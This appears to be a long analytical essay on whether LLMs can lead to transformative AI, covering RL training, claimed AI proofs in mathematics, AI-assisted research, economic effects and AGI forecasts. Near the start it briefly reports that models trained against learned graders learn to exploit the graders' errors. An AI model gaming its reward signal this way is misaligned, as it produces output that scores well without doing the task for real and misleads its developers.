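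RL with verifiable rewards needs tasks whose results a program can check. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, such a program takes little compute, gives the same score every time and makes it clear what the training rewards. But no such program can check whether an essay is good or a piece of advice is wise. For these tasks, developers use a learned grader, as in RL from human feedback, and often call its score a "model-based" reward. This term is unrelated to model-based RL, because the grader does not predict the consequences of an action.

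LLMs learn to exploit the errors of such graders. In the last stage of R1's training, Guo and colleagues used these graders for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit their errors. They described scaling up RL for tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained small models on ordinary chat requests, with a learned grader scoring the responses, and found that these models improved at mathematics and coding nearly as much as models trained on mathematics with checked answers. Models trained on both kinds of request kept the gains in mathematics and made most of the gains on open-ended tasks. This suggests that RL can work on tasks without an answer key. It also fits the view that RL mostly brings out existing ability, since models are unlikely to learn new mathematics from chat requests.

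### How much still comes from imitation

Byrnes went further in the February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, saying that LLMs were "primarily powered by imitative learning", whereas human brains get their power from RL and model-based planning. He gave the example of olympiad problems. Each is supposed to be original, but people have published tens of thousands of them, and they can be solved with a limited number of techniques. An LLM that has seen the techniques can try twenty and find one that works.

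The studies of small models and R1-Zero's starting point both support his view of where the ability comes from. Before this RL, the base model could already solve 15.6% of AIME problems. It had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a good deal of mathematics and many answers written by OpenAI's models. AlphaZero started from random moves and still won some games against itself, which gave it something to learn from. An LLM with random weights, by contrast, would almost never produce a correct proof, so the training would have nothing to reward.

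Byrnes had also said of the olympiad problems that one needs "a broad view of similarity". This makes his claim hard to test, because almost any success could count as similar enough after the fact. Shapira objected that similarity to the training data no longer explains much, since every proof consists of the same few kinds of logical step and so in some sense resembles earlier ones. Byrnes replied with his continual-learning argument that an LLM reaches its limits when new ideas build on one another only in its context window. Earlier in the interview he had offered a more concrete test. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code would be worse at using it than he would be.

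Even if he is right about where the ability comes from, its source does not limit how far it can improve. The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players, then improved through RL until it beat the best of them. But AlphaGo could play endless games, each with a clear winner, while LLMs have comparable feedback only where someone can generate problems and check the answers. Guo and colleagues expect that surpassing human intelligence may take both stronger base models and more RL.

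### Planning without a planner

In 2023 Byrnes said that RL was necessary for dangerous capabilities and that LLMs had succeeded largely because developers had given up on it. He was right that RL was important, at least for reasoning. But developers were able to add it to existing LLMs, and the kind that worked was mostly model-free. R1-Zero's training used neither a world model nor a search program. Howard was also right that the LLMs of 2023 lacked a "planning piece", but a new way of training them supplied much of it.

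A system can learn to plan through model-free RL. When R1-Zero tries an approach in its chain of thought, finds a contradiction and backtracks, it does in text much of what *Tree of Thoughts* did with an outside program. Guo and colleagues call this "in-context search". GPT-6 went further in the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing models of the games as code and planning with them.

Mathematics may also be unusually easy to do without a separate world model. An LLM working on a proof acts only by adding text, and it can work out what a step implies by writing more. An agent that runs a machine or a company cannot work out the effects of its actions so easily, and trying them out may be expensive. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes how Princeton researchers dealt with this problem in a fusion reactor. They trained a network on experimental data to predict when the plasma would become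 unstable, then used its predictions to train a controller by RL. That is model-based RL, and it made sense because mistakes in the real reactor would disrupt it.

Some researchers now do something similar for LLM agents. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* and *Qwen-AgentWorld* both train an LLM to serve as the world model. If agents turn out to need this training for long tasks outside mathematics and code, model-based RL will have supplied part of what LLMs lacked, although it was supposed to replace them.

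## Results in mathematics, AI research and the economy

Most benchmarks use problems that someone has already solved, so a good score may partly reflect training on similar material. Open problems in mathematics are a better test, because no answer exists for a model to learn. An LLM first solved a fairly well-known open problem in May 2026, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

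Byrnes predicted that LLMs would recombine ideas people already had, and would get stuck where new ideas had to build on new ideas. Two proofs from November 2026 are a better test of that prediction than any benchmark.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

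On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's LLM. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof also used, and held back a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Several independently written checkers have since accepted the whole proof.

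The proof adapts a method that Stepanov had used on a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. The method builds a polynomial that has a repeated root at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root at least ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians find repeated roots by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a derivative, so it was unclear what a repeated root could mean for the primes.

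Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over primes up to x, the chain has about √x links. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), this method shows that certain sums over primes stay below a limit only slightly above √x throughout long ranges of x. A zero with a real part of 0.6, for example, would make such a sum climb to about x^0.6, which is a hundred times √x when x = 10^20. Therefore, no zero can have a real part above 1/2. Because the zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, none can have a real part below 1/2 either.

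### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The other proof contradicted what many experts expected. The school method takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. To multiply larger tables, one can cut them into quarters repeatedly and apply his method at each level. The number of multiplications then grows as n^2.81, where 2.81 is the base-2 logarithm of 7.

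By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent cannot be lower than 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and many researchers thought its true value was 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is achievable, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.371 gives about 3 billion operations and 9/4 gives 1 billion.

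The November proof starts from the assumption that a faster method exists. Using that method repeatedly would compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers from the same day help prove that such networks can't become smaller than a certain size, so the faster method can't exist.

Rafael Pass has since found an independent proof that 9/4 is achievable, and other mathematicians have extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. Lean has checked the exponent, though for a version of the problem without division.

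### What kind of system produced the proofs

The Riemann proof came from Claude, a general-purpose LLM, working with a specialist, Alpöge, and a proof checker. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He had seen how two ideas fitted together in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude toward the corresponding situation for the primes.

OpenAI's system is harder to classify. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the November paper to an unnamed internal model. OpenAI also credited an internal model with the Navier–Stokes proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. It is unclear from these descriptions how much search or other software surrounded the model. But even a search program would not have needed a learned world model, because Lean could check each step.

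The checker probably helped the model correct errors as it worked, as well as verifying the finished proof. OpenAI warns that results it has not formalized in Lean may contain errors, and in October it withdrew three such manuscripts in algebraic geometry after someone found a wrong sign. LeCun's worry about uncorrected errors was reasonable for proofs like those. When a model can run its argument through Lean, a wrong sign is caught immediately.

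### Old tools and new concepts

The Riemann proof mostly uses established tools from number theory, including theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, and its general strategy is Stepanov's. In that sense Claude recombined existing ideas, as Byrnes would expect, but human mathematicians do this too. In March the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Claude's chain of theta lifts looks like such a connection.

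Byrnes's stronger claim is about ideas that build on one another. Alpöge and Claude started with a version of Stepanov's argument that counted each root only once. A new construction then made roots count twice, and further theta lifts raised the count again. Some of these steps relied on ideas only days or weeks old, which were presumably not in Claude's training data.

A defender of Byrnes could reply that Alpöge did the learning. His brain kept changing during those six weeks, even if Claude's weights did not, and he could bring what they had worked out into later sessions. This is a real weakness in the evidence, but Alpöge's learning can't be the whole explanation, because he says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

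Mathematicians can't yet say how many new concepts the proof contains. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics. The proof's original length is a poor measure, because much of it was evidently repetition. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but it assumes thirteen of the steps.

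The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this lack of understanding disqualifies the result, because a proof has to give people insight and the AI proofs have not. Their definition is about what mathematics is for, so it doesn't settle what an LLM can do. But it partly overlaps with Byrnes's concern, because a good concept is useful on other problems. If no human or AI manages to use Claude's idea elsewhere, it will look more like the product of a very long search than a new piece of mathematics.

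The matrix paper is a cleaner test because an AI system wrote it, and the system could not have reached the answer by imitating expert opinion, which favoured 2. The paper's argument depends on other new results, including those in the companion papers and a lower bound on the work needed to check whether all items in a list are different. For a list of n items, this bound grows as n times a power of log n. Faisal calls it the first bound of its kind to grow faster than the list, and reports that two outside mathematicians noticed it before anyone at OpenAI did.

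The paper also assigns each tensor (a table of numbers with three or more dimensions) a "price" that behaves like a distance, and derives the figure of 9/4 from the geometry of these prices. If specialists agree that this concept is new, then the system came up with a new concept and built more than a hundred pages of argument on it. Byrnes could reply that the concept refines theories that Strassen and others had already developed. But nearly every advance in mathematics refines earlier work, so it is hard to see what would count against him by that standard.

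His prediction fits some of the other results better. In the Navier–Stokes problem, the question is whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down. People had found a promising approach before any AI completed a proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours before OpenAI announced its proof that the equations can break down, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress that he and Alpöge had made on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine traces related work back to 2013, when Hou and Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder and found that the fluid's motion seemed to become infinitely violent.

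Elliptic curves are the clearest case of AI extending an old method. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A line through two of its fractional solutions usually meets the curve at a third, so a few solutions can generate infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate them. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 using a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

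That failure may not last. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Drawing on decades of earlier work, it had only raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. This result also looked like an extension of an old approach, but the full proof came about three months later.

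On balance, the autumn's results count against the claim that LLMs can't build on new ideas at all. They are consistent with the weaker claim that LLMs do so less efficiently than people and for shorter periods. Six weeks of work on one problem is a much smaller achievement than developing new sciences, which Byrnes says LLMs would never do in a sealed data centre.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

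Mathematics matters for transformative AI mainly through AI research, which also depends on finding better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. But training methods are much harder to test than proofs. Lean can check a proof without an experiment, whereas a training method that works in a small network may fail in a large one, and the large experiment can be very expensive.

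In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and whether an AI "led" a piece of work is partly a matter of opinion.

Even an accurate 26% would not mean a large acceleration. Suppose that AI did this share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. The overall speed-up would be

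1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

so a year's progress would take about nine months. If the share were 90%, progress would be ten times as fast. Most of the gain comes when very little is left for people to do, and a company could automate half its research before outsiders noticed much.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

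In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Conditions may have changed by then, or he may have meant faster releases rather than the index. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

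OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss is the error its base models make when they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026).

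Chinchilla's scaling law implies a slowdown instead. An acceleration suggests that OpenAI found something the law leaves out, such as a better training algorithm or better data. We can't tell from the loss curve whether people or LLMs found it. Either way, the acceleration counts against sceptics who expected next-token prediction to stall for lack of data or computing power. Byrnes's reasons were theoretical, so he could accept the whole curve and still think that a model with a lower loss lacks the abilities he thought earlier LLMs lacked.

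These reports could all be accurate. A lab whose researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish will gain little from faster coding, while a lab that lacks good ideas may gain a lot from an LLM that supplies them. The reports also use different measures (a share of work, an index of capability and an error rate), and none of these directly measures how long the same research would have taken without AI.

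### If language models design their successor

Suppose LLM agents at one of these companies design a new kind of system that learns from its own experience with a world model and needs no pretraining on human text. If this system transforms the economy, Byrnes can say that transformative AI was not an LLM, and his opponents can say that LLMs were enough because nobody had to invent anything else.

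The two sides would agree on the facts but disagree about which one mattered. In his interview with Liron Shapira, Byrnes distinguished an AI's abilities from the algorithm that produces them. His claim is mainly about the algorithm. People trying to make the new system safe need to know how it works, and who invented it matters little to them. But to predict when it will arrive, they need to know whether LLMs can invent it.

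To divide the credit, we need to know how much the LLMs did by themselves. If researchers supplied the central idea and LLMs wrote the code, the sceptics could fairly describe the LLMs as tools. If the LLMs found the idea, tested it and scaled it up without help, they would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. An actual case would probably fall between these two, as the Riemann proof does.

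Byrnes doesn't expect the dispute to arise, because he thinks LLMs will help with this search only in the way programming libraries have. That comparison is harder to defend now than it was in 2025. No library has led a quarter of a company's research, even by a generous estimate, and the matrix result shows that an AI system can find a basic algorithm that people had missed for more than fifty years.

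However, the matrix problem had an exact definition of success. A researcher looking for a brain-like learning algorithm has no such definition, and may have to judge whether a system that performs badly is a dead end or an early version of something important. METR's staff found that LLMs were still poor at a related task, designing new AI evaluations. Companies also have a strong incentive to use their LLMs to improve LLMs, where gains are easier to measure and sell. The successor might then emerge through many small changes, with no clear point at which it stopped being an LLM.

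### Growth, productivity and jobs

LLMs had not come close to transforming the economy by the end of 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in November that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The gain was limited because most of the money went on imports. Adding the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom brought the total to about 0.6%, which an economy growing by 2% a year adds in under four months.

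Even these figures are weak evidence of what LLMs can do, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anything useful later runs in it. The better measure is productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, and Furman called the signs that AI has improved it "debatable and not large".

The labour market looks similar. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that data-centre building had added 319,000 construction jobs above the trend, which is more than the number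 of layoffs attributed to AI.

Layoff counts may miss some of AI's effect on jobs, because companies can also stop hiring. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment in the United States was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). They traced the gap to people employers never hired and named AI as a possible cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers.

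Statistics Canada, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes. Even if AI explained all 1.5 million missing American jobs, they would be only about 1% of employment. That would be a large effect for a technology only a few years old, but far smaller than the movement of most workers out of farming.

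### Office work and physical work

Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, where people mostly handle text, images and code. Sceptics have a much better case in physical work. LeCun made that case in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He pointed out that no robot can do a task without training for it, and that no company has built a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He again contrasted this with teenagers, who learn to drive in hours.

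Waymo's cars come closest. In Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars give over half a million rides a week. A teenager who practises for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles, so Waymo's total is about 450,000 times as large. This comparison overstates the gap, since most of Waymo's miles were spent carrying passengers, not training, and new drivers crash often. Still, LeCun is right that the machines need far more experience than people do.

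The cars also still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Waymo's driving system is a hybrid, though, so it doesn't count as evidence for either side. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with a fast part that combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and a slower part that interprets complicated scenes. Waymo trained the slower part with the help of Google's Gemini. Another network predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo also uses a simulator built on the world model Genie 3. The system belongs in category C of Byrnes's table, and it uses prediction and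 simulation for much of what LeCun would use them for.

The lack of capable robots also counts against the proposed alternatives, at least so far. V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's design most closely, planned only one arm movement at a time. LeCun argues that language is easy for machines and the physical world is hard, which may be true of every current design.

If LLMs remained confined to office work, physical work would limit their effect on the economy. If half of all work is physical, the two halves depend on each other, and AI does the office half instantly, then by the same arithmetic as before, output could at most double. A doubling would be extraordinary, but it would happen once, whereas the industrial revolution began growth that has continued for two centuries. The limit would disappear if LLMs designed robots that could do the physical half, so it also depends on whether LLMs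 can do research. Williams, however, raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest problems in mathematics may not extend far beyond abstract fields, and that such a model might struggle to plan a wedding.

### What slow effects can and can't show

A weak economic effect has at least two explanations. LLMs may lack abilities the work requires, or companies may be slow to use the abilities LLMs have. Companies have to reorganise jobs, connect old software and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and regulators have to approve some uses. The models in use in November 2026 had been available for months at most. Open Philanthropy's remark about the industrial revolution also applies, since a visitor to England in 1810 would have seen little of its eventual effect in the national figures.

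This argument can be used to explain away any disappointing number, so it helps to look at where adoption has been fastest. AI companies have the best models before anyone else, and their staff know how to use them. If slow adoption were the only obstacle, progress at Google DeepMind should have accelerated sharply once AI wrote most of its code, but by October it had not. The reason could be a shortage of computing power for experiments, or something LLMs can't yet do.

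Byrnes's own test, whether an LLM can build a billion-dollar company unaided, also depends less on how quickly existing firms change, because the LLM would need only customers. No LLM has done this yet, and the law still requires people to sign for some things on a company's behalf. If LLMs keep failing after people have removed the legal and practical obstacles, and always need help with the same kind of decision, that will be much stronger evidence for the sceptics than flat productivity.

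## Expert surveys, forecasts and how earlier predictions fared

In a survey published in March 2025, most of the AI researchers who answered a question about scaling doubted that scaling would produce AGI. Forecasters have since changed their dates for AGI several times, and some earlier predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed.

### What researchers thought about scaling

The survey came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society whose president had convened 24 researchers to report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered the question on AGI, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. That month, Fortune (2025)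 ran a news agency report that presented the result as support for LeCun's view of LLMs.

The phrase "current AI approaches" in the question was vague. It could mean the base models of 2023, the reasoning models that were then about six months old, or all of deep learning, including MuZero. An engineer who thought LLMs needed a better memory could answer "unlikely", and so could a follower of Sutton who thought model-based RL still lacked a crucial algorithm.

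*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the current paradigm more carefully, as pretraining large transformers on human data, then fine-tuning them in several stages, including RL, to get a model with fixed weights. It counts topics that many researchers already study with leading models as "evolutions" of this paradigm, and predicts that AGI will need some of them. Someone who agreed with all of this could still have told AAAI that scaling alone was unlikely to work. The 76% is therefore much stronger evidence for the mildest sceptical claim, that LLMs need an added component, than for the claim that LLMs are a dead end.

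Some respondents may have had symbolic methods in mind, which apply explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That judgement looks doubtful after 2026, when LLMs produced major proofs with little symbolic help beyond a proof checker.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. AAAI warned of self-selection bias in the embodied AI answers. The 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 respondents.

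No large survey appears to have repeated the question, so it is unknown how many of AAAI's respondents would give the same answer after the results of 2026. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a much bigger survey, with 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, but they asked mainly about risks, benefits and responsibilities. They object to surveys that treat researchers as forecasters, because a single median hides how uncertain and divided the field is.

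### Surveys about dates

Other surveys ask when AI will reach a given level of ability, whatever its design. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered the *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Their median estimate was a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median was 2060.

The wording of the question changed the median forecast more than the year of news between the two surveys did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report drafted largely by LLMs and checked by people, notes that the median moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the "full automation of labor" instead. The two questions describe similar events, so many respondents can't have had a settled date in mind.

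The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent figures, from a panel that answered between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the median date if that happened was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, and the corresponding median date was 2047.

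The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave about an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 if we interpolate between the experts' conditional estimates of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate questions.

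The same experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least on the scale of agriculture's. Their median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) that it would arrive by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many of the experts evidently thought AI might transform the world before it met the panel's definition of AGI. None of these figures shows which AI design they expected to cause that transformation.

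### How forecasts build in an answer

Some forecasters do assume a particular design, usually without drawing attention to it. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, built for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then projected when someone could afford that much. The median estimate was around 2050.

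A simplified version shows how such a model works. Suppose the largest training runs use a thousandth of the computation required, and that developers use five times as much each year. They will reach the target in

log(1,000) / log(5) = 4.3 years

If the requirement is 100 times higher, reaching it would take another 2.9 years. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by more than a factor of 100, and the wait gets longer if spending grows more slowly. But the model also makes a more basic assumption, that as much computation as the brain uses is enough to get AGI, without anyone having to invent anything fundamental once it is available. The RAND report describes this as "assumed rather than demonstrated".

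A sceptic would add a second condition:

time to transformative AI = the longer of (time until there is enough computation) and (time until someone invents the right algorithm)

If the invention takes ten years, it doesn't matter whether enough computation is available in four years or seven. Byrnes thinks the world already has more than enough computation, so in his view the wait depends entirely on the invention, and forecasts based on computing power are almost no help in predicting how long it will be. The direct approach, which estimates the computation needed to imitate human writing, also leaves out the invention.

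More recent forecasting models have kept Cotra's basic structure. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computation this would take, adjusted for better algorithms. Extrapolating from time horizons is easier to defend than comparing AI with the brain, because LLMs have already improved a lot on METR's measure. But someone who thinks LLMs will stop improving at some longer time horizon has no reason to accept the extrapolation.

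### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if transformative AI requires a new breakthrough, as sceptics claim, this need not add much time. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers are nine years old, so by this rule a comparable breakthrough should arrive in about nine years. A breakthrough as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, should arrive in 16 years.

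Those are medians. Alexander also puts a 25% chance on the first kind of breakthrough within three years and on the second within five. A simple formula gives the same figures:

chance of a new paradigm within t years = t / (a + t)

where a is the number of years since the last one. With a = 9 and t = 3, the chance is 3/12, or 25%. The table applies the formula to four of the landmarks on Alexander's list.

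| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The result depends almost entirely on which row is chosen, and the dispute about LLMs is largely about how fundamentally AI methods must change to reach AGI. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects LLMs as a route to AGI, so the second row fits his view. The brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects might belong in the third row or even the fourth.

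The formula also gives the time until the next breakthrough of a certain size, which may not be the one that leads to AGI. AlphaZero was a breakthrough in RL, but it did not lead to a general system. If AGI needs two such discoveries, or one particular discovery among many possible ones, the wait could be much longer. *From AGI to ASI* concludes that true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to forecast, which seems right given how few past examples there are.

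Alexander also responds to the objection that later discoveries may be harder than earlier ones, arguing that the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and that AI can now help them. Another objection is that developers would need time to scale up a new method, since the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander replies that most of that time was spent scaling up, and that the big computers now exist. This reply is weaker for world models, which lack suitable data as well as computing power.

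The essay also argues, independently of Lindy's Law, that if LLMs stopped improving, the leading companies would quickly test the alternatives researchers have already proposed, and progress would resume from where LLMs had stopped. On this view, one can forecast AI by extending the trend in LLMs even if something else eventually replaces them. The argument works if one of the existing proposals is good enough. Byrnes's experience of RL research, where decades of attempts at flexible hierarchical planning failed, is a reason to doubt that one is.

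Byrnes nevertheless reached a similar practical conclusion in 2023, saying that ten or twenty years was plenty of time to invent and scale up a new technique. Alexander's formula gives a breakthrough as large as the transformer a 53% chance of arriving within ten years and a 69% chance within twenty. It gives one as large as deep learning 38% and 56%. Thane Ruthenis guessed in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) that the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years. All three disagree with people who cite the limits of LLMs as a reason not to worry about AI for decades.

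### Predictions that LLMs would fail

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn, for example, that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. He thought no text in the world explained this because it was too obvious to write down. A little over a year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions easily.

The interview may have added the answer to later training data. But LLMs also handle many variations on the example, so that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. LeCun underestimated how much everyday physics one can infer from text. His broader argument, that text is an inefficient way for machines to learn about the physical world, could still be right, but his theory was a poor guide to which facts LLMs would lack.

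*A Bear Case* is a better test because Ruthenis made many predictions at once and said what would undermine them. He expected that each new GPT model would bring smaller gains, that reports of AI systems innovating by themselves would prove misleading, and that LLMs would still be no more than useful tools in the 2030s. He also doubted that much longer chains of thought would lead to mathematics "being solved".

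The first prediction looks wrong, given GPT-6's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But Ruthenis was writing about models made larger through pretraining, and we can't tell from GPT-6's name how much of its improvement came from pretraining. The matrix multiplication proof is strong evidence against the second prediction. Mathematics is not solved, since several of its most famous problems are still open, but LLMs have gone much further than he expected. He wrote that solving mathematics "might invalidate the rest of my predictions", so by his own standard his forecast about the 2030s is now less secure.

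His predictions were more accurate for tasks that are hard to check. He predicted that RL would not generalise much beyond fields where work is easy to verify, and METR's staff still found no useful ideas among the evaluations that LLMs designed in late 2026. The experiments in which training on chat requests improved performance in mathematics are evidence against his prediction, though only for small models.

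Byrnes made far fewer predictions that can be scored. In the February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, he admitted that he would probably have guessed too low, but also said that he "never really had a strong take one way or the other". His firm predictions from 2023, that transformative AI would not arrive that year and probably not the next, were correct, but most people who believed in LLMs would have agreed with them. His admission is still informative, because a theory that explains the limits of LLMs should ideally have predicted some of what they went on to do, or ruled it out.

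Supporters of other designs have also been too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast, made with about 75% confidence, that by 1 February 2026 a small model would match GPT-4 while constantly updating its own weights. No published model had done this by then.

### Predictions that LLMs would soon be enough

In an August 2023 interview about scaling, Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. He was roughly right, but by then developers had added RL on checkable problems, long reasoning and tool use, so the forecast's success doesn't show that scale alone was enough. *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, asks where the field would be if researchers had decided around the release of GPT-4 that scale was all they needed.

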